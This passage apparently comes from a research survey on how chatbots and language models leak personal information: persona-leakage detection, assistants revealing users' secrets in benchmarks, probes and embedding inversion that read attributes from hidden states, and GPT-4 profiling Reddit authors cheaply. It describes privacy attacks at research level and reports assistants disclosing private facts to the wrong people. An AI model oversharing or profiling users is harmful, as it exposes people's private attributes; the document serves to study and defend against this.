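S is hard to compute because nine out of ten pairs match unrelated items, and a plain average would mostly reflect those pairs. The best version of the detector therefore uses a sparse alignment, which gives each pair the weight max(0, score − τ), with the threshold τ set so that the weights add up to 1. If four pairs have scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 and 0, then τ is 0.25, the weights are 0.65, 0.35, 0 and 0, and S is about 0.80. A plain average would give 0.40. Training then strengthens the two likely links, while an unrelated utterance such as a greeting gets zero weight and has no influence.

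For 80% of speakers, the detector's top-ranked pair was truly aligned (a precision at 1 of 0.797). BM25, a standard formula for keyword search, achieved 68%, and random guessing 11%. Most of the improvement over keyword search came from contrastive training, because a version with plain averages already reached 76%. Other ways of choosing weights reached up to 79%. The sparse version scored 78% at the two other margins that Xu and colleagues list, so its small lead over the other weightings is weak evidence that it works better.

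Keyword search found a leak in two thirds of cases by matching words, even though the software was meant to stop workers from copying their personas. Many of the leaks in this corpus are closer to "I have four kids" than to the remark about painting. Finding all of a speaker's leaks was harder than finding one. When the detector could return exactly as many pairs as were aligned, 67% of its choices were correct, compared with 50% for keyword search.

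### What the chatbots disclosed

Xu and colleagues then tested chatbots in place of human speakers. Each bot received one speaker's side of a conversation and replied as the other speaker, across 60 dialogues and 770 utterances. For each reply, the detector retrieved the ten most similar persona lines, and three annotators marked which of them the reply leaked.

| Speaker | Had a persona | Utterances that leaked | Leaked facts rated sensitive |
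|---|---|---|---|
| Language Model | No | 2.1% | 6.5% |
| Seq2Seq-Attn | Yes | 4.4% | 6.5% |
| P² Bot without persona | No | 8.9% | 10.8% |
| Lost in Conversation | Yes | 14.7% | 9.4% |
| P² Bot with persona | Yes | 37.2% | 16.9% |
| Humans | Yes | 43.8% | 27.8% |

The first two are small networks of an older design. Lost in Conversation, built on the language model GPT, had received the best human ratings in a chatbot competition. P² Bot had the best automatic scores at the time. It also provides the clearest comparison, because Xu and colleagues ran it with and without a persona and found that adding the persona made it leak four times as often.

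Bots that stay in character disclose more because their training rewards disclosure. They learn to predict what the PersonaChat workers wrote, and 44% of the workers' messages reveal something from the persona. A bot that draws on the persona predicts such messages better. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a program had to pick the true next message out of 20, and its accuracy rose from 32% to 51% when it could see the speaker's persona. They also tested how well bots revealed their personas by asking people which of two personas a bot had. People got this right 81% of the time for the best bot with a persona and 59% of the time for a similar bot without one.

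A bot can disclose its persona only if it is able to use it. Seq2Seq-Attn had a persona and leaked little of it. Zhang and colleagues found that adding a persona made a similar model's predictions slightly worse, so weak bots may have leaked little because they used their personas poorly.

No one had instructed these bots to keep anything secret. The 37% therefore shows how much a bot reveals when it is meant to disclose information, and is a poor estimate of how often an assistant would reveal its owner's private information.

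Xu and colleagues are also concerned that P² Bot leaked in 9% of its utterances without a persona, but a bot cannot disclose facts it was never given. Some matches are surely coincidences, because many personas include a dog or a love of music. Others may come from the human side of the conversation, where a question like "How old are your children?" implies that the bot has children.

Sensitive facts made up 31% of the persona lines overall and a similar share of what humans leaked, but a smaller share of what the bots leaked. The bots may have tended toward common topics such as hobbies. However, the shares for the weaker bots are based on very few facts. The 6.5% for Language Model is probably two facts out of 31.

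The detector worked better as a warning system on bots than on people. Its top ten results included 83% of the facts leaked by Lost in Conversation and 77% of those leaked by P² Bot with a persona, but only 67% of those leaked by humans, perhaps because people hinted more.

### Assistants that hold a user's profile

Xu and colleagues also tested Siri, a commercial assistant. In 2020, someone other than an iPad's owner asked Siri, "Where do I live?", and it displayed the owner's name and home address. Today's assistants have access to far more personal information. Some developers put facts about the user into the model's context, the text it receives before it replies, as ChatGPT does with stored memories. Others let the assistant search the user's messages and documents.

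When an assistant repeats a fact from its context, it isn't inferring anything, so this is usually not indirect leakage. The risk is that the fact reaches the wrong person. Researchers judge this by contextual integrity, a theory that defines privacy as sharing information in line with the norms of a situation. For example, it is appropriate to share a patient's blood pressure with a doctor but not with a landlord.

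Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran the closest modern counterpart to the chatbot test of 2020. They used a language model to invent 48 people in four communities and to write nearly 32,000 chats, emails and other documents for them. Some documents contain secrets, such as a surprise party or a planned resignation, along with a list of who may know. An assistant speaks as one of these people and searches that person's documents before each reply. Another model plays an acquaintance and tries to draw out a secret within ten rounds.

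On average, five models revealed the full secret to someone who should not have known it in 15.8% of conversations. Direct questions succeeded in 16.3% and indirect ones in 15.3%, so steering the conversation toward a related topic worked almost as well as asking. An instruction to protect secrets reduced the average to 5.1%. Llama 4 Maverick's rate fell from 18.7% to 0.5% under direct questioning, but Kimi K2's rose from 14.6% to 18.1%. The search step fetched documents containing forbidden secrets in about 62% of turns with or without the instruction, so protecting the secrets depended on the model not revealing what it had just read.

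The more messages an assistant writes, the more chances it has to disclose a fact where it doesn't belong. In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) gave models invented profiles with about 147 facts each and asked for messages to recipients such as a landlord or a loan officer. They counted a fact as violated if it appeared even once in a message where it did not belong, over about 46 tasks with five attempts each. They also measured completeness, the share of necessary facts that a message included.

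| Model | Facts violated at least once | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

These percentages are cumulative, so they are higher than the rate for any one message. For GPT-5, the share of violated facts was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40, and it reached 25.1% only with five attempts at each task. If a fact has a 0.2% chance of appearing in each message, it has about a 33% chance (1 − 0.998²⁰⁰) of appearing at least once in 200 messages. The cumulative figure is the relevant one for someone who uses an assistant every day.

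GPT-4o has a low violation rate partly because it says less, as its completeness shows. When Mireshghallah and colleagues gave GPT-5 stricter privacy instructions, it likewise omitted necessary facts along with the inappropriate ones. In the experiment by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, however, a privacy instruction also made models more willing to share secrets with people who were allowed to know them. Those secrets were obvious, and an instruction probably helps less when, for example, a message to a financial aid office should include the user's income but not other financial details.

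Mireshghallah and colleagues suspect that models overshare because developers train them to be as helpful as possible. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) supports this, reporting that further training for helpfulness can make a model bring up remembered private details where they are irrelevant, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. PersonaChat bots learned to disclose from dialogues in which people disclosed things, while a modern assistant may learn it as a side effect of being trained to help. *Got a Secret?* (2026) found that AI agents also disclose more after seeing other agents do so.

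Models leak some kinds of facts much more often than others. *AgentCIScope* (2026) tested 12 agents (models that use applications such as email and calendars) on 936 tasks. Credit card details leaked in 17.1% of cases, US social security numbers in 29.4%, and personal preferences in 84.7%. "I am a vegan" states a personal preference, as do many PersonaChat lines. Models infer religion, health or location from such facts, though each one seems harmless alone.

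All these rates would probably be higher if hints counted. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues count only complete revelations, and Mireshghallah and colleagues require the message to state the entire fact. The painter's remark would not count in either test, although it could have counted in PERSONA-LEAKAGE. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) shows that even harmless replies can carry traces of a secret a model was told to keep.

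An assistant can also reveal something that its user never told it. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who mentions the date of an appointment in one session and a booking code in another. A directory entry in a third session shows that the code belongs to a counseling program at a particular clinic. The three sessions together reveal that the user is in counseling, though none of them states it.

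Yang and colleagues built 288 cases of this kind and asked a model for something ordinary, such as a message about a changed payment date. The model was briefly told not to volunteer private facts. A case counted as disclosed if at least two of three answers stated the whole connection between the person, the service, the place and the date. With the full history in its context, Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, disclosed the connection in 22.9% of cases. With six memory systems that store and retrieve only parts of the history, the rate was between 5.9% and 13.9%. Six other open models also disclosed such connections, but none had more than 31 billion parameters, so the rates may not apply to the leading assistants.

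A stronger privacy instruction roughly halved disclosure with one memory system, from 11.1% to 5.9%, but barely changed it with another, from 13.9% to 13.2%. A second model that checked each answer and deleted unnecessary details brought both rates close to zero.

In the most informative test, Yang and colleagues left the sensitive details in place but replaced the names and codes that linked records with a different label each time they appeared. In 207 cases, the service, place and date all remained visible, yet disclosure from the complete history fell from 25.6% to 8.7%. A filter that looks for sensitive words would have rated both versions equally risky.

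## Reading personas from hidden states and embeddings

A chatbot's hidden states can reveal a user's attributes before the chatbot starts to reply. These states usually stay on the machine that runs the model, but some systems split the model so that a phone computes the first layers and sends only the resulting numbers to a server. Search systems also store embeddings of private documents in databases. Both arrangements look safe because people can't interpret a list of several hundred numbers by reading it.

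### Overlearning

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, tested what information hidden states contain. They trained small networks on simple tasks, then trained a second network to predict something else from the first network's last layer. One of the first networks was trained to tell men from women in photographs of faces. From its last layer, the second network could predict the person's race with 62% accuracy, compared with 43% for always guessing the most common race. Song and Shmatikov call this overlearning, meaning that a model trained for one task also encodes sensitive attributes that the task does not require.

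The same happened with text. The attack identified which of 137 people had written a Yelp review 33% of the time, against a baseline of 16%, using a network that predicted the review's star rating. It identified which of 151 people had written a tweet 38% of the time, against a baseline of 7%, using a network that predicted the author's age. The tweet result is less convincing because each author has only one age, so recognizing the author helps predict it. Recognizing a Yelp reviewer helps much less with predicting a rating, since each reviewer gives many different ones.

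Part of the explanation is that unrelated tasks need the same features. Song and Shmatikov compared a network trained to recognize gender with one trained to recognize race, and found that their lower layers had learned very similar features early in training. Something similar probably happens with text. A reviewer's exclamation marks and favorite adjectives help predict both the rating and the reviewer's identity.

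Overlearning also makes a network easy to convert to another purpose. Song and Shmatikov retrained the age network to recognize authors, using a new dataset one fiftieth the size of the original. The retrained network was 13 percentage points more accurate than one trained from scratch on the same new dataset.

Language models should encode even more about authors than these networks do, because predicting the next word rewards it.

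### A classifier that reads personas from GPT-2

The attack by Li and colleagues on chatbot embeddings, introduced earlier, applies this idea to conversations. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, to continue the crowdworkers' dialogues in PersonaChat. For each utterance, they then took the hidden state at the last token. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so only this state can reflect the whole utterance.

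The adversary passes the hidden state *h* to a classifier with two layers:

p = softmax(W₂ × g(W₁ × h))

W₁ and W₂ are tables of numbers that the classifier learns, and g is a simple nonlinear function. Each layer also adds a constant, which is left out here. Softmax turns the output into 4,332 probabilities that sum to 1, one for each persona sentence. The classifier's first choice was right for 37.59% of the test utterances, compared with 0.72% for always guessing the most common persona sentence.

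### How much of the score is inference

The 37.59% applies only to labeled utterances, which are those that support one of the speaker's persona sentences. Only 32,147 of PersonaChat's 162,064 utterances, or about 20%, are labeled. The rest are greetings, questions, remarks about the weather and facts that the workers improvised. If the attack learned nothing from those, it would name a correct persona sentence for about 7.5% of a user's utterances. Even so, the chance of at least one correct guess over seven messages would be about 42%, assuming that the messages are independent. But the adversary would also have several wrong guesses and no certain way to tell which guess was right.

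A more serious concern for this topic is that the classifier may not be inferring anything. The utterance "I am a vegan" states its persona sentence outright, so a classifier that gets it right has recovered a stated fact from a numerical summary. Inference would mean, for example, deducing veganism from a complaint about a restaurant's menu. Because the labels come from Dialogue NLI, which favors stated facts, some unknown part of the 37.59% reflects recovered statements rather than indirect leakage.

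Whether an attribute was stated or inferred makes little difference to the user, because someone who intercepts embeddings cannot see the text and learns something new either way. Measuring how much the hidden state adds to the text would require training a second classifier on the words of the same utterances. If that classifier scored just as well, the attack would show that GPT-2 preserves what people say, but not that it infers attributes they left unstated.

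The score may also understate the leak, because a list of 4,332 persona sentences probably contains some as similar as "I have a dog" and "I have two dogs". If an attack picks one when the other is correct, that counts as a failure, even though the two sentences reveal nearly all the same information.

### Flattening the attacker's predictions

Li and colleagues also developed a defense that changes the chatbot's training. The defender trains an imitation of the attacker's classifier alongside the chatbot. As the classifier learns to read personas from the hidden states, the chatbot is trained to produce hidden states that the classifier cannot read. This adds two penalties to the chatbot's usual penalty for poor next-token prediction.

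The first penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the classifier's prediction and a uniform one, which gives every persona the same probability. With C personas and a predicted probability pₖ for persona k, it is

KL = −(1/C) × Σₖ log pₖ − log C.

Suppose there are four personas. The penalty is 0 if the classifier gives each one a probability of 25%, and about 3 (with logarithms to base 2) if it gives one of them 97% and the others 1% each. Training therefore pushes the chatbot toward hidden states for which the classifier gives all personas similar probabilities.

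The idea comes from *Privacy Regularization* (Mireshghallah, Inan and colleagues, 2021), which aimed to keep hidden states from revealing who had written an email. The paper explains that the penalty does not simply punish correct guesses because a chatbot trained that way could learn to make the classifier reliably rule out the true author, which would also reveal who the author is.

The logarithm is essential to this penalty. Li and colleagues include it at first, but then give a shortened form, −(1/C) × Σₖ pₖ, and cite the 2021 paper for the simplification. Because probabilities sum to 1, the shortened form always equals −1/C, a constant that training cannot reduce. In the example with four personas, it would be −0.25 for both predictions. The formula in *Privacy Regularization* keeps the logarithm, so the shortened form is probably a misprint. The defense's success does not prove this,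 because the second penalty could have been enough on its own. Checking the released code is the only way to tell which version ran, but a rebuilt defense needs the logarithm for this penalty to affect training.

The second penalty is on mutual information, which measures how much the hidden state H and the persona S reveal about each other:

I(H; S) = Σ p(h, s) × log [p(h, s) / (p(h) × p(s))]

When the mutual information between the hidden states and the persona is zero, the two are independent, and no attacker, however powerful, can do better than the majority baseline. The KL penalty only guarantees that the defender's own classifier fails. But nobody can calculate mutual information exactly for long lists of numbers, so training reduces an approximation of it.

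With both penalties, the attack's accuracy fell from 37.59% to 0.53%, slightly worse than always naming the most common persona sentence. The chatbot's perplexity rose from 14.8 to 19.7, which means it was in effect choosing among about a third more equally likely tokens at each step. Li and colleagues' conclusion that the defense preserves the chatbot's "powerful generation ability" therefore seems generous. Some loss is expected, because what people say about themselves helps predict how the conversation continues.

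The hidden states may still contain information about the persona despite the 0.53% result. When Li and colleagues grouped the persona sentences into eight clusters and had the attacker predict only the cluster, the attack scored 30.26% against the defended chatbot, compared with 22.67% for always naming the largest cluster. An adversary who can't tell which of 4,332 sentences applies may still learn roughly what kind of fact it is, which could be enough for someone who wants to know whether a user has a health problem.

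### Why censoring often fails

Song and Shmatikov had tried similar defenses, which they called censoring, on their own networks. The table shows the results of training each network against a simulated attacker.

| Network's task | Attribute attacked | Majority baseline | No defense | Censored | De-censored | Accuracy on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of a tweet's author | Author | 7% | 38% | 34% | 37% | 76% → 58% |
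| Rating of a Yelp review | Author | 16% | 33% | 27% | 31% | 58% → 57% |
| Gender in a photo | Race | 43% | 62% | 53% | 59% | 90% → 90% |
| Indoor or outdoor scene | Type of scene | 1% | 31% | 13% | 20% | 91% → 91% |

For tweets, censoring ruined the network's performance on its own task and barely hid the author. A stronger penalty did not help. Earlier researchers had reported better results, but they tested their defenses with logistic regression, a weaker attacker than the one the network had trained against. When Song and Shmatikov gave the test attacker the same design as the training attacker, much more information leaked.

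De-censoring is an attack they developed against such defenses. The adversary trains an uncensored network to predict the attribute, then trains a translator to convert the censored network's numbers into those the uncensored network produces for the same input. Finally, the adversary infers the attribute from the translated numbers. In the Yelp case, this restored about two thirds of what censoring had hidden.

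Song and Shmatikov's results suggest that censoring can sometimes suppress overlearned information, although they conclude that it cannot. Their second method, which reduces mutual information as Li and colleagues' second penalty does, cut the accuracy of guessing the type of scene from 31% to 2%, close to the baseline, and lowered the network's performance on its own task by less than two points. It was less effective at hiding race, and they report no results for it on text. Because the results vary, nobody can assume censoring has worked without testing it against a strong attacker.

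They also trained gender classifiers on photographs of people of a single race and then applied them to faces of four races. The attack still recognized race with 61% to 62% accuracy, almost as well as when the training photographs included people of all races. Censoring requires a list of attributes to hide and examples of each, so it cannot target an attribute that never varies in the training data.

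The defense for GPT-2 depends on a list too. It is trained to hide 4,332 persona sentences, which don't cover attributes such as a user's dialect. It also protects only the final hidden state. When Song and Shmatikov censored one layer of a face network, an adversary could still build an accurate classifier for the sensitive attribute from another layer. A service that runs the first half of a model on a phone would send hidden states from the middle of the model, which this defense isn't trained to protect.

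### A chatbot's picture of its user

Persona sentences are an odd target because few adversaries care about details such as whether someone likes to ski. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, studied attributes that employers and advertisers care about: age, sex, education and socioeconomic status. They wanted to find out whether a chatbot infers these attributes about its user, and to show the user what it inferred.

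They studied LLaMa2Chat-13B, an openly available chatbot from Meta. Since they had no real conversations labeled with these attributes, they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat write 13,900 of them. In a typical instruction, they requested a conversation between an assistant and a male user that "reflects this user's gender". To read an attribute such as age, they added an unfinished sentence in the chatbot's voice, "I think the age of this user is", and trained a probe on the hidden state at its last token. The probes were linear, meaning each computes a weighted sum of the 5,120 numbers in the hidden state and turns it into a probability.

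Reading an attribute does not show that the chatbot uses it, so Chen and colleagues also tried to change it. They trained a second set of probes on the hidden state at the end of the user's last message, without the added sentence. A probe's weights define a direction *v*, along which the hidden state looks more and more like that of, say, a wealthy user. While the chatbot wrote its answer, they replaced the hidden state *h* in ten of its layers with

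h + 8v.

For each attribute, the chatbot answered 30 questions whose answers might depend on that attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. It answered each question twice, with opposite settings. GPT-4 then had to match each answer to its setting, and would have been right half the time by guessing.

| Attribute | Possible values | GPT-4 agreed with the label after reading the text | Probe's accuracy | Answers matched to the right setting |
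|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 4 | 88% | 98% | 100% |
| Sex | 2 | 93% | 94% | 93% |
| Education | 3 | not reported | 96% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 3 | 95% | 97% | 97% |

Some of the changes were disturbing. The chatbot normally suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but when the user's socioeconomic status was set to low, it claimed there were no direct flights. In a later study, one participant asked for a ten-day itinerary for the Maldives and received an eight-day one after setting the status to low.

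The probes' accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-4 agreed with the labels nearly as often, except on age, from reading the text alone and without training on the labels. The imaginary users evidently made their attributes obvious, as the instructions required. Chen and colleagues note that accuracy rose in the later layers, which suggests to them that the probes relied on more than the words themselves. But later layers might just arrange information from the words so that a linear probe can use it more easily.

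Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a general test for this problem. A probe's score should lie between a floor, which is what simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best that anyone could do with the full input. The informative number is the share of the gap that the probe covers:

(probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg applied the test to several well-known probe studies, including the one by Chen and colleagues. A baseline that used only the text of the conversations, and had no model of the user, matched their probes' accuracy. High accuracy on these conversations therefore cannot show that the chatbot has a model of its user.

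The steering experiment is better evidence. Changing the hidden state along one direction made the answers fit a different kind of user, so that direction does influence what the chatbot writes. Garg's test does not address this result, because it measures only what a hidden state contains. But the experiment does not show how strong the influence is in an ordinary conversation, since adding eight times *v* in ten layers may change the hidden state much more than any real user's messages do.

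### Probes on real conversations

Chen and colleagues built their probes into a dashboard that showed 19 people, as they chatted, the personal attributes the probes inferred from the chatbot's hidden states. After six turns, the dashboard was right about age, sex and education 78% of the time on average. Several participants were surprised by its accuracy, five found it uncomfortable to see, and seven worried about their privacy.

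The majority baseline here is higher than the dashboard's 78% accuracy. All 19 participants had at least a college degree, 17 were between 18 and 34, the other two were over 35, and 11 were women. The dashboard's categories were broad, with "adult" covering ages 18 to 64 and "college and beyond" treated as a single level of education. Labeling every user an adult woman with a college education would have been right about 86% of the time, or 82% if the two oldest participants were over 64. The 78% is therefore no evidence that the probes could tell these people apart. The dashboard was also less accurate for women than for men, at 59% compared with 70% averaged over all turns.

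A reading could be wrong about the user but still correctly describe how the chatbot represented them. One man found that the chatbot kept suggesting dresses for a party, and the dashboard showed that it had classified him as a woman. Chen and colleagues saw several such cases. These cases support the steering experiment because the probe's readings matched the chatbot's behavior even when they did not fit the user.

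Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, ran a much larger test with people who had reported their own attributes. They used 8,011 conversations from PRISM, a collection of chats between language models and 1,500 people from 75 countries, and 26,521 English conversations from a second collection, with participants in India and the United States. They trained linear probes on the hidden states of two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. No participant appeared in both the training and test data, which guards against overlearning, where a probe could match a person's style to an age it had already seen for that person instead of inferring the age.

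In the later layers, the probes generally beat both random guessing and the majority baseline, but not by much. For Gemma on the second collection, macro F1 mostly stayed below 0.3. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes equally, regardless of their size, so always guessing the largest class scores poorly. With five classes, the largest of which contains 40% of the people, that strategy gives a macro F1 of only 0.11. In that case, a score of 0.3 would mean that the hidden states contain some information about the user, but far less than the 94% to 98% on role-played conversations suggests. Asking a model directly for the attributes worked little better. Kimi K2.6, a much larger open model, beat the majority baseline on PRISM only for gender and English proficiency.

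Neplenbroek and colleagues conclude that models struggle to infer such attributes from a single conversation. Another possible explanation, based on Garg's ceiling, is that a single conversation may contain little to infer from. In an experiment where Garg could calculate the ceiling exactly, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 on new data. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the model still captured about four fifths of the information available beyond the floor. Nobody knows the ceiling for a chat about travel plans. If it is low, even perfect inference would get a low score, and the same model might learn much more from a year of someone's chats.

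Neplenbroek and colleagues also measured how much a real user's conversation changes later advice. They appended questions about salaries, benefits, politics, law and medicine to each conversation and compared the answers that different groups received. Where groups differed significantly in the salary a model recommended, the gap between the most distant groups was $360 on average and never more than $571. Between individual conversations, recommendations differed by up to $20,000. The topic of the conversation predicted the advice much better than the user's attributes did. A user who has been discussing job applications gets a different figure from one who has been planning a trip, and topics are unevenly distributed across groups. Chen and colleagues' steering shows how a chatbot can use a strong signal about its user, but these results suggest that ordinary conversations rarely contain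 such a signal.

### Rebuilding sentences from embeddings

Every attack so far needs a list of possible answers, whether personas or age groups. An adversary who can turn an embedding back into text needs no list. Earlier attempts at this, called embedding inversion, recovered a jumble of words, most of them as uninformative as "the" and "to". Li, Xu and Song (2023), in *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect*, rebuilt whole sentences. (Haoran Li and Yangqiu Song had also worked on the persona attack.)

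Their adversary holds the embedding of a sentence and can query the embedding model, but does not know its parameters. The adversary collects similar sentences, obtains their embeddings and trains GPT-2 to write each sentence from its embedding. The embedding f(x) takes the place of the first token, after a conversion to the right length if necessary. GPT-2 then learns to predict the words in order by minimizing

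−Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | f(x), w₀, …, wᵢ₋₁).

This is ordinary language-model training, except that the embedding is added at the start. When the adversary later intercepts a stranger's embedding, GPT-2 generates a sentence that fits it.

Li, Xu and Song tested the attack on five embedding models, using separate PersonaChat utterances for training and testing. In one example, a speaker mentions loving plants, hiking and environmental activism. GPT-2's reconstructions preserved the love of plants for all five models, and hiking and activism for three of them. One reconstruction, worded differently from the original, reads in part, "I love plants and have a love for hiking."

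A control experiment shows that the embedding was the source of the recovered words. Li, Xu and Song trained a second GPT-2 without the embedding to guess each utterance from its first word and the earlier conversation. It recovered 23% of the words, compared with 60% to 72% for the attack.

Tragoudaras, Aslanidis and colleagues repeated the experiments in *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2025). The table gives both sets of results on PersonaChat, as ranges across the five embedding models. "Names" are the names of people, places, organizations and the like.

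| Attack | Word-level F1, 2023 | Word-level F1, 2025 | Names recovered, 2023 | Names recovered, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging each word in the vocabulary separately | 23–37% | 21–48% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Predicting a set of words one by one | 36–41% | 50–57% | under 1% | under 2% |
| Writing the sentence with GPT-2 | 53–63% | 53–63% | 28–56% | 26–51% |

The results for GPT-2 replicated well, but the older attacks did better than Li, Xu and Song had reported. The best of them came within about ten points of GPT-2 on word-level F1, and was slightly ahead on a second dataset of questions and sentences from Wikipedia. But an attack can raise its word-level F1 by recovering function words such as "the" and "to", which make up more than half of the words in PersonaChat. Names are a better measure of what an adversary gains, and the older attacks still recovered almost none of them.

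PersonaChat is an easy target for inversion. Its utterances average 12 words, and the corpus contains only 1,425 different names, so GPT-2 had seen many of the test names during training. The Wikipedia dataset contains 46,567 names, and the attack recovered only 15% to 18% of them in the 2023 experiments. When reconstructing a question about the population of Fresno in 2010, it usually produced a question about some city's population in 2010, but missed "Fresno" in seven of ten attempts. Inversion recovers the subject of a sentence better than its details. This loss of detail does little to protect personal attributes such as religion or illness, which the subject alone can reveal, but it does more to protect a home address.

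Tragoudaras and colleagues also tested whether embeddings leak the embedding model's own training data. They took Wikipedia sentences from that data and had a language model blank out the names. For example, a sentence about Erwin Rommel's birth became one about a person born in some location. They gave the embedding of each blanked sentence to the GPT-2 attacker, which had been trained on PersonaChat but not on these sentences. Then they compared the probabilities GPT-2 assigned to the true names and to a set of plausible false ones.

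Without the embedding, GPT-2 assigned true and false names about the same likelihood, with average log-likelihoods of −11.1 and −11.3 in one of the four comparisons. With the embedding, the figures were −10.4 and −13.3. These numbers suggest that GPT-2 with the embedding could only help an adversary who already has two candidate names to choose between, which is weaker than Tragoudaras and colleagues' conclusion that an adversary can recover sensitive information from the training data. Assuming natural logarithms, −10.4 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 33,000 per token, so GPT-2 would practically never write the true name by itself. Most of the gap also comes from the false names becoming less likely rather than the true ones becoming more likely.

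The experiment also does not show that the embedding model memorized anything. Blanking out the names left other clues, such as "Germany" and the date of birth in the sentence about Rommel. An embedding model could associate those clues with German names and places without having stored the sentence. Telling the two explanations apart would require running the same test on comparable sentences that the embedding model had never seen, but Tragoudaras and colleagues tested only sentences from its training data.

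## Asking a model about the author of a text

Reading attributes from hidden states takes training data and access to a model's internals. An adversary can do without both by pasting someone's writing into an ordinary chatbot and asking about the author. This task is called author profiling, and before chatbots, researchers trained a separate program for each attribute.

PAN, a yearly competition in digital forensics and the analysis of writing style, included author profiling from 2013 to 2018. The organizers provided texts, often tweets, with one to three known facts about each author, usually gender and age. Contestants trained classifiers on these examples, using clues such as parts of speech and short sequences of letters. A classifier trained to predict gender could not predict age, so each new attribute required new labeled texts.

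Such texts are hard to get. *SPARC* (2026) describes one solution, a collection called RedDust. Its makers searched Reddit, a large discussion site, for sentences in which users state facts about themselves, and used these statements to label the age, gender, profession, hobbies or family status of more than 300,000 people. But this method works only for people who state such facts.

A general-purpose language model can infer an author's attributes without being trained on labeled texts. Staab and colleagues tested GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, on data from the 2018 PAN contest, in which programs had to guess an author's gender from 100 tweets. The best contestant in English, trained on 3,000 labeled authors, was right 82.2% of the time. GPT-4, with no training on the task, guessed correctly for 1,715 of 1,900 authors, or 90%. The comparison is inexact because Staab and colleagues lacked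 the official test data and used 1,900 authors from the training data instead. Still, GPT-4's lead of about 8 points is large compared with the differences among the top three contestants, who were within 1.2 points of each other, and with chance variation, which is typically less than one point for a score on 1,900 authors.

In another experiment, they gave GPT-4 census records of foreign-born New Yorkers instead of text those people had written. Each record had one fact missing, and GPT-4 had to infer it from others such as neighborhood, income and job. It beat the majority baseline on all five attributes. On place of birth, income and gender, it nearly matched classifiers trained on about 100,000 such records. So GPT-4 has already learned a good deal about which kinds of people live where and do which jobs, which an adversary would otherwise need a large dataset to learn.

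### The Reddit experiment

Because PAN covers so few attributes, Staab and colleagues built their own dataset, PersonalReddit. It contains 5,814 comments that 520 Reddit users wrote between 2012 and early 2016. Two of the researchers read all the profiles and labeled what they could infer about eight attributes: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. They gave each label two ratings from 1 to 5, one for how certain they were and one for how hard it was to work out. They could see which forums the comments came from and use a search engine for the hardest cases.

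They produced 1,184 labels. The examples below paraphrase comments that Staab and colleagues invented to avoid exposing real users. The last column gives GPT-4's accuracy on five of the attributes (location, age, occupation, place of birth and income), counting only labels with a certainty of at least 3.

| Hardness | Labels | Example | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 311 | The author mentions having a master's degree (education) | 85% |
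| 2 | 561 | The author was six during the 1969 moon landing (age) | 78% |
| 3 | 223 | The author was in first grade during the moon landing (age) | 78% |
| 4 | 66 | The author had to do Swiss military training before university (male) | 84% |
| 5 | 23 | Half of the local ancient ruins are now in the British Museum (Athens) | 69% |

About a quarter of the labels are at level 1, where the author more or less states the fact and GPT-4 had to find it rather than infer it. But GPT-4 did almost as well at levels 2 to 4, so its overall score doesn't depend on stated facts. It found level 4 easier than level 3, probably because level 4 cases require obscure knowledge more than reasoning. The level 5 figure is uncertain because it is based on only 13 answers, nine of them correct.

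GPT-4 missed 15% of the facts at level 1, which is odd because these should be easy to find in the text. Some of the misses may come from the labels or the scoring. A guessed age counted as correct if it was within five years, but "Ohio" did not count for someone from Cleveland.

Staab and colleagues based their main result on the 1,066 labels with a certainty of at least 3. The models saw the comments and their dates, but not the names of the forums, and had to explain their reasoning and give three guesses for each attribute. GPT-4 did best of nine models. Its first guess was right for 85.5% of the labels, and one of its three guesses was right for 95.2%. Its first guesses were most accurate on sex (97.8%) and least accurate on income (62.5%). Only 40 labels were for income, and GPT-4 tended to answer "low income" where the researchers had put "no income". With two guesses, it got 87% of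 the incomes right.

The top-3 figure is less impressive than it looks, because more than half of the labels are for sex, relationship status, income and education, which the models picked from lists of only two to six options.

Larger models did better. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, scored 51%, and the 70-billion version scored 66%.

Staab and colleagues describe GPT-4 as close to human performance. The labels were human judgments, so people score 100% by definition. A fairer standard is how often two people agree. When both researchers labeled about a quarter of the data, they agreed on 222 of the 246 labels that both were fairly certain about, or 90%. GPT-4 agreed with a labeler almost as often as another person did. On the 222 labels that both researchers accepted, its accuracy rose to 92.7%, which suggests that some of its apparent errors elsewhere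 were due to doubtful labels.

### Cost and memorization

The two researchers spent a week of eight-hour days labeling the profiles, or 112 hours between them. At $20 an hour, that would cost about $2,250, or $4.30 per profile. GPT-4 processed all the profiles in 27.5 minutes for about $20, or four cents each. Staab and colleagues therefore report that the model was about 240 times faster and 100 times cheaper. The model handled eight requests at once. With one request at a time, it would have been only about 30 times faster than one person, but an adversary has no reason to do so. The price matters more than the speed because it determines whether someone can afford to profile every user of a forum.

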